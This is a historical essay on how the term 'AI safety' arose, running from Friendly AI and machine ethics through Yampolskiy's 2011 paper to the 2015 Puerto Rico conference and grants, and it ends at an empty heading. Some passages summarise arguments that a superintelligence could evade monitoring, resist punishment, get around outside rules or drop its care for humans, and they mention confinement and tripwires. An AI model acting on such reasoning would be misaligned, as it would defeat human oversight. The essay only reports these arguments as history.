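# The name "AI safety": how it was coined and how the field's boundaries have changed

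## The vocabulary before 2011

"AI safety" is a name for work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. People who use the name disagree about which harms it covers. Some mean human extinction, others a hiring program that discriminates against women or a car that fails to brake. The phrase came into regular use around 2011, in a small community that worried about machines more intelligent than people. The worry itself is much older. People had already described it in several other vocabularies, and those who used one mostly didn't read work that used the others.

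Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks a person can, whereas a chess program handles only one. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people at almost all of those tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of drastic and permanent damage to humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out that idea in a 2002 paper. A war that killed a billion people would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild, but a permanent worldwide tyranny could meet it without killing anyone.

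The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing, made the argument that ties these ideas together. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every such task would design better machines than people can. Its successors would design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it (quoted in the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*). In 1970 he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he wanted an association for the purpose, but nobody set one up until the 1990s at the earliest.

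### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American born in 1979 who had no formal education after high school, developed Good's proviso further than any other writer. By 2000 he was using the term "Friendly AI" for a machine that would satisfy it. In July of that year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's later name), the first purpose it stated to the tax authorities was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the founders meant to build the AI themselves, with friendliness as a design requirement.

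Few people were talking about the idea yet. In October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) reviewed who was thinking about it in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, a message to a futurist mailing list. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had heard his talk on Friendly AI at a recent gathering. Minsky worried that an AI told to solve a famous math problem might wipe out humanity to prevent anyone from interfering. Yudkowsky thought this a beginner's stage of the problem, complained that Minsky wouldn't discuss it further, and wrote him off. This is only Yudkowsky's side of the story. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more willing to talk, but he pictured a Friendly AI that grew more intelligent slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky expected its intelligence to rise very fast and wanted Goertzel at least to agree that designers should prepare for that.

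In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a text of nearly book length that the institute published itself, set out the idea in full. It defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit and do not harm humans, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition set no upper limit on how advanced a system could be, so Yudkowsky argued that designers could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, which it could outgrow. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. That left designers to work on the AI's goals, hence the subtitle, *The Analysis and Design of Benevolent Goal Architectures*.

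"Friendly AI" referred to behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, whether or not it came from a particular mechanism such as human friendship instincts copied into software. Yudkowsky admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty accounts of such behaviour. Part of his answer was to let the right action depend on the facts. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, and each believes its side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller needs no instruction about left or right, because it can find out which side produces fewer accidents and send the cars there.

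In the ideal case he described, a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one of its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them had. He presented this as an ideal to start from, before any trade-offs. But he held that a real Friendly AI should be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including any intention that it become independent of them.

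The obvious objection resembles Minsky's. An AI asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the solar system into computing hardware, killing humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that the story frightens an audience only because everyone in it, including the sceptic, can tell that the behaviour is unfriendly. People use some complicated machinery to make that judgement, and if an AI could fully understand it, there might be no need to compromise on the design. This argument depends heavily on whether an AI could understand the machinery, and arguably also on whether it would act on that understanding, since it could know what people would call friendly and still not do it. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer in 2004, that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

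"Friendly" also meant more than harmless. One of Yudkowsky's quick summaries of the goal included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he thought the benefits of success could be as large as the harm from failure. Law had little place in the plan. In the table of contents, the policy chapter marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs, and selective support for the right projects with a plus sign.

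The term "Friendly AI" reached the mainstream of the discipline in December 2009, with the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It was the first edition to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. By then the institute had begun to write "safe" instead of "Friendly", as in its 2007 mission of developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI.

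### Machine ethics

University researchers who wanted well-behaved machines usually worked under another name, "machine ethics", which the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop introduced in *AI Magazine* in 1987. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think explicitly about which values those are. He suggested "a theory and practice of machine ethics", in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's three laws for fictional robots. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of machine ethics as a field to a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in the autumn of 2005.

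Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, were among its central figures. They often started from medical ethics. In one kind of case, a patient refuses a treatment that would help, and the nurse must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. The Andersons gave a program a set of such cases with the answers that ethicists agreed on, and the program derived a general rule for weighing the patient's autonomy against the harm and the lost benefit. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen surveyed a wider range of approaches in *Moral Machines* (2008). They compared top-down designs, where programmers write in a moral theory, with bottom-up designs, where the machine learns moral behaviour, and they expected that a workable system would need some of both.

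"Artificial morality" and "computational ethics" meant much the same as "machine ethics". A related term, "roboethics", focused more on the duties of the people who design and use robots.

Machine ethics and Friendly AI were both about putting good values into machines, but they dealt with different kinds of machine. The Andersons' program advised on a patient's refusal, and it was not going to rewrite itself or gain control of vast resources. If it reasoned badly, a nurse could overrule it and a programmer could correct it. Yudkowsky started from an AI that nobody could overrule or correct, and his main concerns (self-improvement, keeping goals stable while the AI alters its own code, extinction) hardly came up in the machine ethics literature. Neither group took much notice of the other. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky was still writing that, as far as he could tell, there were no major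 existing works on his topic for him to cite.

### Safety as engineers define it

The word "safety", meanwhile, already had a working definition in engineering. In the discipline often called safety science, which includes engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants or medical devices, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property and the environment.

The key word in that definition is "unacceptable". Risk here combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and every useful machine carries some. So engineers list the ways a system can hurt someone, estimate the risk of each, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators, standards committees and the public judge what is acceptable, and their judgement varies by setting, with people tolerating more risk from a motorbike than from a lift, for example.

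By this standard, Friendly AI is an odd goal. Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect Friendly AI "creates zero risk", and although he meant this as an ideal, a safety engineer would not normally start from zero risk. Friendly AI must also be benevolent, whereas a lift that never hurts anyone is safe even if it does humanity no further good.

The engineering definition of safety covers harm from superintelligence, since human extinction is harm to health. The engineering method is harder to apply. It relies on failure records, component tests and experience with earlier models, and in 2001 nobody could supply any of these for a machine that rewrites itself. The definition also covers many harms unrelated to superintelligence, such as injuries from faulty brakes, so anyone who put the words "AI" and "safety" together would get an equally broad term, even if they wanted a narrower one.

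### The mailing lists, the institutes and the blog

The idea of Friendly AI developed among the Extropians, a Californian movement of technological optimists. Max More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in the late summer of 1988. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, puts the print run at 50 copies and dates an email list to 1991 and a conference to 1994. Around 1990 the Extropians grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*, a later, informal account, so these numbers are rough. The Observer (1995) found some of them packed into an apartment in Culver City and described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, whose plans included freezing their brains and founding a floating country. The Extropy Institute's own literature described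 using technology to overcome the biological, psychological and cultural limits on human life. AI was one of the Extropians' many interests, and they were mostly hopeful about it.

Still, many of the people who later wrote about the dangers posted on the list, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Goertzel, the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Anders Sandberg. A narrower list, SL4, started in February 2000. Its name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked futurist ideas by how badly they would startle a newcomer. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderation to keep the discussion on advanced topics. That probably suited the regulars, but it was not a way to win over computer scientists who doubted the basics.

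Bostrom brought the subject into a university in 2005, when he became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2012, by the community's own count, it was still the only major research institute besides Yudkowsky's that worked largely on existential risk. Blogs brought the subject a wider readership. Hanson started *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily about rationality and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those posts to seed a community site, LessWrong, where many of the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows first heard of the institute.

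The institute stayed small. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. Its gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, and in November of that year it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff in February 2011, and the published notes (Karnofsky 2011) are the best description of the institute at that time. It was spending about $500,000 a year. It had four full-time employees on salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, plus a few researchers who received room, board and $1,500 a month. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it received over the previous year.

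Karnofsky was a fairly sympathetic visitor who agreed that an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk. But he saw few achievements that would impress an outsider, and he told the staff that the people best placed to judge their arguments might be "more or less ignoring you". This was only an impression, as he said he knew little about AI research himself, but the publication record supports it. By its own count, the institute had more peer-reviewed papers due out in 2012 than it had published from 2001 to 2011. The staff told him that they were trying to get into academic journals. They were warier of his suggestion that they develop commercial products, since general knowledge about building AGI could help somebody else build an unfriendly one first.

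The institute wasn't completely isolated. Shane Legg, who had won a $10,000 prize from its Canadian branch, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and Goertzel, who did build AI systems, had been the institute's director of research. But these were personal ties, and the institute kept its own vocabulary. Throughout the interview with Karnofsky, the speakers use "FAI" and "UFAI", for friendly and unfriendly AI. "AI safety" appears once, in a comment that someone from the institute added to the notes afterwards.

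## Who coined "AI safety"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is usually credited with coining the phrase "AI safety" in 2011. His employer makes the claim most firmly. The university wrote in a *Q&A* (2024) that he "coined the term" in a 2011 publication, and in another story, *Heading off catastrophe*, that he "literally" coined it. The Lifeboat Foundation, which gives a yearly award to people who warn of dangerous futures, honoured him in December 2025 under the headline *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"*. The interview series Closer To Truth, in its profile *Roman Yampolskiy*, says a little more cautiously that he is "widely credited" with coining it.

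These statements may not be independent. The Lifeboat Foundation's sentence about the coinage matches the university's almost word for word, and its list of his work (containment, safety engineering, theoretical limits) also appears in the Closer To Truth profile. The statements probably come from the same biography, so their repetition adds little evidence for the claim.

Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as coining a name. Somebody may have written the words "AI safety" before Yampolskiy did, but he could still have been the first to announce a field under that name. The researchers who made the name common a few years later may have taken it from him or from somebody else.

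### The paper

Yampolskiy gave the talk behind the claim at PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, Greece. PT-AI's *Program* (2011) lists it at noon on 4 October, in a half-hour slot that included questions. Anders Sandberg chaired the session, and the next speaker discussed how to control a dangerous AI that only answers questions. Nick Bostrom spoke on "the control problem" after lunch. So the conference included some people who already worried about superintelligence, as well as machine ethicists such as James Moor, who gave the closing keynote.

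In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy argued that machine ethics was "a wrong approach", as the subtitle puts it. He complained that most papers in that field only repeated that machines need ethics and then argued over which ethics to install, whether Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish. Since people do not share one set of moral norms, no choice could satisfy humanity as a whole. Even a machine that passed a moral version of the Turing test, by matching a person's moral behaviour, would sometimes behave immorally, as people do. He thought nobody should accept that from a machine they had designed. He concluded that designers should give up on what Moor called "full ethical agents", machines that deliberate about right and wrong, and build machines that are inherently safe and obey the law.

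He relied on a long quotation from Robin Hanson for the part about law. Hanson thought that if robots settle disputes with people under a law both sides accept, and trade for what they want, people need not care much what the robots want. Even when robots become vastly more capable, he thought, people will mostly need them to respect property rights, much as a retiree choosing a country to live in cares whether its people are law-abiding.

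The complaint about ethics also applies to the appeal to law, because laws differ from country to country and an engineer building a law-abiding machine has to choose among them. A defender could reply that legislatures and courts give people an agreed way to settle what the law is, and that ethics has nothing similar. That reply seems right for a delivery robot, but less clearly so for a superintelligence, which no court could punish.

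The paper's proposal is milder than its subtitle. Yampolskiy asked for scientific work to "supplement" the philosophy, and he wanted safety engineers to keep up with developments in machine ethics. He also discussed ways of confining a superintelligent machine so that people could use its answers without letting it act on the world.

His "grand challenge" for the new field was to find safety mechanisms for self-improving systems. If a machine can design its successor as well as a human engineer could, its original safeguards must survive thousands of generations of redesign without human involvement. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. Otherwise, a safe machine might design an unsafe upgrade that is both more capable and more dangerous.

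Yampolskiy himself reported the main doubts about this challenge. Some researchers thought the problem had no solution, or that nobody could prove a solution correct. Errors multiply as a system gets more complex, and in a self-improving system a single bug would void every guarantee. A hardware fault or short circuit could introduce such a bug even if the system started without one. He did not answer these doubts but gave them as reasons for calling the problem a grand challenge.

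Safety engineers settle for acceptable risk, but Yampolskiy was asking for proof, at least for his field's central problem. That standard is closer to mathematics than to the safety engineering his field was named after.

He considered research towards AGI unethical because an AGI could outcompete people in every domain and leave them vulnerable to extinction, and because it might be conscious, in which case experiments on it could make it suffer. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the next page, where he argued against rights for robots on the grounds that machines cannot feel pain, or at least that designers could make them feel nothing. He proposed review boards like those that vet medical experiments. A board of AI experts would decide whether a project was ordinary AI for a limited task or might lead to AGI. Projects that might lead to AGI would lose their funding or face a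 partial or complete ban, with an exception for work on safety measures.

The review boards show how he limited the subject. His examples of harmless research were programs that sort mail or check spelling, which he called "certainly ethical" because they pose no existential risk. Such a board would have had no reason to stop a limited program that treated people unfairly. So although the words "AI safety engineering" could cover any harm from any AI, the field he described was mostly about machines that could replace or wipe out humanity.

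Finally, he asked practising computer scientists to take over a subject that, he wrote, had belonged to philosophers and science fiction writers for decades. He wanted them to experiment with limited AI systems, and he called for specialised peer-reviewed journals and conferences. He hoped these would attract more scientists, who would then produce algorithms and experiments.

### How the paper uses the words

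Yampolskiy announced "a new field we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'". He also used "AI safety" without "engineering" or "engineers" after it five times in the paper, but never defined it or presented it as new. The first use comes two sentences after he named the field, where he mentions "a common theme in AI safety research", so he evidently had existing research in mind.

Another of his papers gives a good idea of which one. The day before, at the same conference, he had presented *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), a survey of proposals for dealing with superintelligent machines. ("Singularity" was a popular name for Good's intelligence explosion.) The survey contains nearly the same sentence about a common theme, but there the theme is common in "singularity discussion forums". So "AI safety research" in one paper referred, at least in part, to the mailing-list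 and blog discussions that he gave a less respectable name in the other. Elsewhere in the survey he called the field "singularity research". He did not explain the different wording, but "AI safety research" was surely more acceptable to computer scientists.

In his conclusion he wrote that "the topic of AI safety" had slowly begun to appear in mainstream publications, and he suggested that advocacy by organisations like the Singularity Institute might be the reason. He therefore claimed no credit for the topic, and nothing in the paper reads as a claim to have coined the phrase. The phrase may still have been new, since a writer can use a new phrase for an old topic.

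The year is also uncertain. The programme shows that "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" was in the title of Yampolskiy's talk by October 2011, but the wording of the text is harder to date. According to PT-AI's *Call for Papers* (2011), speakers applied with abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words and submitted full papers in December, after the conference. PT-AI later announced that the book had come out in September 2012, with a copyright date of 2013. In one of the passages containing "AI safety", Yampolskiy addresses the "authors and readers of this volume", so he presumably wrote that passage for the book. He may well have said "AI safety" in his talk in Thessaloniki, but the evidence for the short phrase is the printed text, which is somewhat later.

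### Earlier uses

People in the same circle had been writing about "safe AI" for years. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, used the phrase repeatedly in a message he posted to the SL4 list and a list on AGI on 9 May 2003. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of overlooking politics. The institute trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be best able to handle the problem. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and that the owners of those computers, not the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He argued that only a public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an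 agency to monitor development.

Hibbard compared such rules to the ones that stop companies from selling dangerous cars and household chemicals. So in 2003 "safe AI" already meant something like what "safety" means to a product regulator, even though the AIs he had in mind were superintelligent. He also found the institute's guidelines too vague to enforce, because they let the programmers or the AI define words like "good" and "valid", and a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. The institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. But he used "safe AI" to describe the kind of machine he wanted, not as a technical term or the name of a field.

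Yudkowsky used both "safety" and "Friendly AI". In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagined an AGI researcher objecting that anyone who delayed development "to work on safety" would lose to projects that cared nothing for Friendly AI. In this passage, "safety" already names a kind of work. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft handbook chapter, has one section on the challenge of ensuring that AI "operates safely" as it approaches human intelligence and a separate section on the ethical issues of the near future.

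The closest precedent is *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory paper from the Singularity Institute. In it, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) included early research about "catastrophic AI risks and AI safety technologies" in a list of work the institute could build on. They still called their own approach "Friendly AI" and used "AI safety" only once, expecting readers to understand it without explanation.

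Yampolskiy knew this paper and could easily have picked up the phrase there. He cited a web version of it, dated 2011 and with no authors listed, in the same sentence where he credited the institute with bringing the topic of AI safety into the mainstream. However, the wording may have changed since 2010, because the copy now in circulation carries the institute's later name and has a reference with an access date of May 2012. The text still calls the organisation "the Singularity Institute" throughout, which suggests that whoever prepared the new copy mostly left the prose alone.

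"AI safety" appears once in Karnofsky's interview notes from early 2011, but in the comment added afterwards, so it is weaker evidence of when the phrase was in use. Even so, the notes and the 2010 paper together make it likely that people at the institute were using the phrase by the time Yampolskiy spoke in Thessaloniki.

Yampolskiy himself wrote that "some concrete work" in the new field had already begun, citing three papers by the computer scientist Diana Gordon-Spears. She presented the earliest, on "well-behaved" machines, at a machine-learning conference in 1998. A later one was about assuring the behaviour of agents that adapt.

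On this evidence, Yampolskiy was probably not the first to write "AI safety". Who was first also matters less than the award citation implies. "AI safety" follows the same pattern as "food safety" and "road safety", so English speakers can form it without having seen it before. An earlier use could always turn up, perhaps by an engineer who meant only that a program must not crash.

### Naming a field

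Yampolskiy has a much better claim to have named a field than Hibbard, who wanted safe machines, or Yudkowsky and colleagues, who mentioned safety technologies in a list. He announced a discipline, set its central problem, described the experts it would train and asked for journals. He did this in an academic book, under a title visible on the contents page. But the name he announced had three words, and he changed what he meant by it twice in the next two years.

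The first change came in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a longer version of the paper that Yampolskiy wrote with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. It repeats the announcement of "a new field which we will term" AI safety engineering, along with much of the earlier text, but recommends nearly the opposite approach. The 2011 paper had quoted Hanson with approval on law-abiding robots. Yampolskiy and Fox quoted him again but called his extension of the idea to superhuman machines "incorrect". They argued that a superintelligence would have no selfish reason to keep the law, because it could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing that people could offer in trade. They also argued that any rule imposed from outside would fail, because a machine cleverer than its makers could find a way around it.

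Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that the machine must want to cooperate. Safety engineering now meant giving an AI goals that cover the whole range of human values, and preserving those goals while the AI rewrites itself. One value would not be enough, because an AI that maximised only happiness, for example, might leave people passively wired to a current that stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains. This approach was essentially Friendly AI, a name they also used and called "the technical term of art".

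Yampolskiy and Fox also identified an obstacle to the grand challenge from mathematical logic. Löb's theorem implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Before approving a successor that reasons with the same system, an AI would have to establish that the successor's proofs can be trusted, and the theorem implies that it may be unable to do that even for its own proofs. They did see one advantage, that an AI with good goals would itself try to protect them, because changing a goal makes it less likely to be achieved.

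The longer paper also softened the policy. The 2011 paper had condemned AGI research in general, but the longer one called only research "without careful safety design in advance" unethical. It supported the review boards with precedents, including the rules for recombinant DNA experiments that biologists drew up at the Asilomar conference in the 1970s, which scientists have largely followed. The phrase "AI safety" was not yet settled either. The 2011 paper called for journals devoted to AI safety research, while the longer one called for journals devoted to the *ethics* of future AGI, even though the 2011 paper had argued that ethics was the wrong approach.

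The second change came in 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published an interview with Yampolskiy. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, asked him how machine ethics differed from AI safety engineering. Yampolskiy answered that machine ethics tries to build an artificial ethicist, which would pass judgement on people and perhaps decide who lives, and that nobody could punish it for a wrong decision or take the power back. Safety engineering, he said, treats an AI as a product, and the designer's only concern is product liability, meaning whether the system strictly follows its specification. He contrasted a drone that picks its own targets with one that finds possible targets and waits for a person to decide, though he admitted that real cases are less clear-cut.

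Muehlhauser thought the two approaches complemented each other. Constraints might be enough for the limited AIs of the day, but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would need human values. Yampolskiy had taken the same position in his paper with Fox, but now rejected it. He agreed that safety engineering could work only on machines that are not fully autonomous, but said fully autonomous ones could never be safe and nobody should build them. He argued that no programmer could write down human values, because they are inconsistent and keep changing. Even if the values were fixed, nobody could verify that a self-modifying machine more intelligent than its makers would keep to them.

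He added that a truly intelligent machine would come to see its fondness for humans as a bias and remove it. Muehlhauser objected that what counts as rational depends on an agent's goals, so an AI that had human flourishing as a basic goal, and not just as a means to something else, would have no reason to regard it as a mistake. Yampolskiy pointed to people who grow up with serving God as their basic goal and later abandon it. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, recognised the experience but doubted that the same would happen to an AI with a cleaner design than the human mind. He conceded that even such an AI would sometimes change its goals. He thought the question was whether people could make that risk small enough to be worth taking, especially if others were about to run less careful systems.

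The person defending machine ethics was thinking here the way safety engineers normally do. Yampolskiy, the advocate of safety engineering, said that the best anyone could get was a "probabilistically safe" system, which he did not consider safe. When Muehlhauser asked whether this left any winning options, Yampolskiy said no. He didn't think the world would agree not to build such machines, and he thought safety engineering would at best delay the trouble.

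The interview also uses "AI safety" more broadly than "AI safety engineering". In his opening question, Muehlhauser said that Yampolskiy considered machine ethics the wrong approach "for AI safety" and safety engineering the right one. AI safety here is the goal, and people can disagree about how to reach it while working in the same field. Yampolskiy accepted the usage and said he wanted the issue of AI safety to become as well known as global warming. "AI safety engineering" had referred to one side of the argument, but "AI safety" could also include people who were trying to give machines good values.

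### Whose use spread

In its first few years, Yampolskiy's name for the field had only modest success, even among people who knew his work. The LessWrong post announcing his paper with Fox was titled *Three new papers on AI risk*, although the paper's own title included "safety engineering". In August 2014, MIRI (2014) published a post on the groundwork for safety engineering, about machines that, unlike a chess computer, could pursue goals in almost any setting. MIRI may have taken the wording from him, since he had been a visiting fellow there and the institute had interviewed him about the phrase the year before. But MIRI had been writing about safety in one form or another since at least 2007, so it could also have influenced his wording.

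The name reached many more researchers through an open letter on AI research in 2015 and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. Yampolskiy can be credited with this wider use only if there is evidence that whoever wrote those texts got the name from him. The Lifeboat Foundation's citation gives his paper's title and conference, which supports the date but doesn't show influence. A footnote to his work in one of the later texts would not be enough, because its writers could have cited him on how to confine an AI and still taken the name from the Singularity Institute or from ordinary English.

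## How "AI safety" became the name researchers accepted, 2012 to 2016

Around 2012 the people who worried about superintelligent machines used several names for their subject, often in the same piece of writing. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, wrote a series of posts for LessWrong in which "AI risk" meant the danger and "AI safety strategy" meant working out what to do about it. The people who did this work were "AI safety researchers" or "x-risk reducers" (short for existential risk). "Friendly AI" now named only one plan among several. Muehlhauser listed forming a Friendly AI team alongside raising awareness, finding ways to confine an AGI, and influencing which technologies arrive first. Someone who thought Friendly AI was hopeless could still have an AI safety strategy, so "AI safety" was the more useful name for a community that disagreed about plans.

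The institute chose a new name partly for how it would strike academics, and the name contained neither "safety" nor "Friendly". In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) expected some supporters to complain that the new name didn't express what the institute did, but said its market research had found this to be an advantage. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's activities can change over time. The institute took university departments as its model and listed some suitably general names,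 such as the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave many outsiders their first full account of the subject. He called its central difficulty "the control problem", a term he had already used in Thessaloniki in 2011. He compared it to the problem of employing someone who may have other aims and is hard to supervise, except that here the employee would be far more capable than the employer. Developers could try to limit what a superintelligence can do, for example by confining it or installing tripwires that shut it down, or they could try to shape its goals. Bostrom thought limits would work for a while at best.

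The name "the control problem" suited superintelligence but little else. A program that misreads X-rays is dangerous, but a hospital can stop using it, so it poses no control problem in Bostrom's sense. Engineers also already used the word "control" in control theory, which deals with problems such as keeping an aircraft steady.

The AI profession had considered these worries once before, in 2008 and 2009, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society, ran a panel on the long-term future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quoted the panel's findings. The panelists were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but they agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to "minimize unexpected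 outcomes". A researcher could therefore support some of the work without believing in the scenario that had led Yudkowsky and Bostrom to it.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation founded in 2014, relied heavily on this common ground. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and its founders included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The institute published the programme in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's talk without permission.

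The scientific organising committee included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (the textbook authors), Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and all three founders of DeepMind. Many people from the older discussions also attended, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg, Hibbard, and the machine ethicists Moor and Wallach. After an opening overview, the conference had four main sessions, on economics, on how and when people might create human-level AI, on the intelligence explosion, and on law and ethics. The intelligence explosion session, roughly a quarter of the programme, was subtitled "science or fiction?", and its questions included whether "friendly AI" was possible. The law session the next morning covered liability for self-driving cars.

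The conference led to an open letter, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reprinted in full on 11 January. The signatories recommended research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "superintelligence", and its closest reference to a danger is "potential pitfalls". Russell and colleagues explained in the accompanying research priorities that "beneficial" meant beneficial to society and "robust" meant that the benefits are guaranteed.

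Hardly any AI researcher could object to this, and many signed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatures on 11 January. When AAAI's magazine printed the letter later that year, under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor put the number at nearly 7,000, and the Future of Life Institute eventually counted over 8,000. The text was mild enough for both people who worried about extinction and people who wanted fewer software bugs to sign it, so we can infer little from the signatures about what the signatories feared.

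The word "safety" entered through what people wrote about the letter and the conference. In its introduction, CSER described the signatories as "AI scientists and AI safety researchers", and gave Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as examples of the safety researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute made the same distinction in its report on the conference, and mentioned that Bostrom had spoken on "superintelligence safety research". In January 2015, these two institutes still used "AI safety researcher" to mean someone who worked on superintelligence, as distinct from an ordinary AI scientist.

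The conference organisers also used the name. The Future of Life Institute headed its account of the event "AI safety conference in Puerto Rico", although this was not the official title. The account is dated October 2015, but an archived encyclopedia article, *Future of Life Institute*, cites it under that heading with a retrieval date of 19 January 2015. This suggests that the organisers were calling the event an AI safety conference within two weeks of holding it, but the evidence is weak because an editor could have changed the citation's title later without changing the date.

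### The grants

Elon Musk, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million on 15 January for research grants. According to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" and that he agreed with them. "AI safety" was Musk's paraphrase of "robust and beneficial", the wording the researchers had signed. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money was for technical research on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

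The institute announced the results on 1 July. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) reported that nearly 300 applicants had competed and that 37 teams would share about $7 million for up to three years. Another $4 million remained for the areas that proved most promising. The total exceeds Musk's $10 million because the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, had added $1,186,000, the figure given in Good Ventures' grant record, *Future of Life Institute*.

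The projects varied widely. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI would study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values, which was close to the old Friendly AI programme. Three teams would develop ways for an AI to learn what people prefer by watching them. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, wanted learning systems to detect when they were failing to cope with a new situation. Other grants funded a study of AI's economic effects and a project on keeping AI-driven weapons under meaningful human control. The Oxford and Cambridge centres received £1 million for policy and technical research. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) connected this research to the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people.

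Funders and reporters used different names for this work. Good Ventures recorded it under "Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction", Fortune (2015) wrote about researchers working to prevent calamities, and Kumar used "keeping AI robust and beneficial". In its August newsletter, the Future of Life Institute (2015) called the winners "37 AI safety research teams", a label that included an economist and a weapons researcher. Seven months earlier, two institutes in the same network had used "AI safety" to distinguish Bostrom and Yudkowsky from AI scientists in general.

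### Short-term and long-term safety

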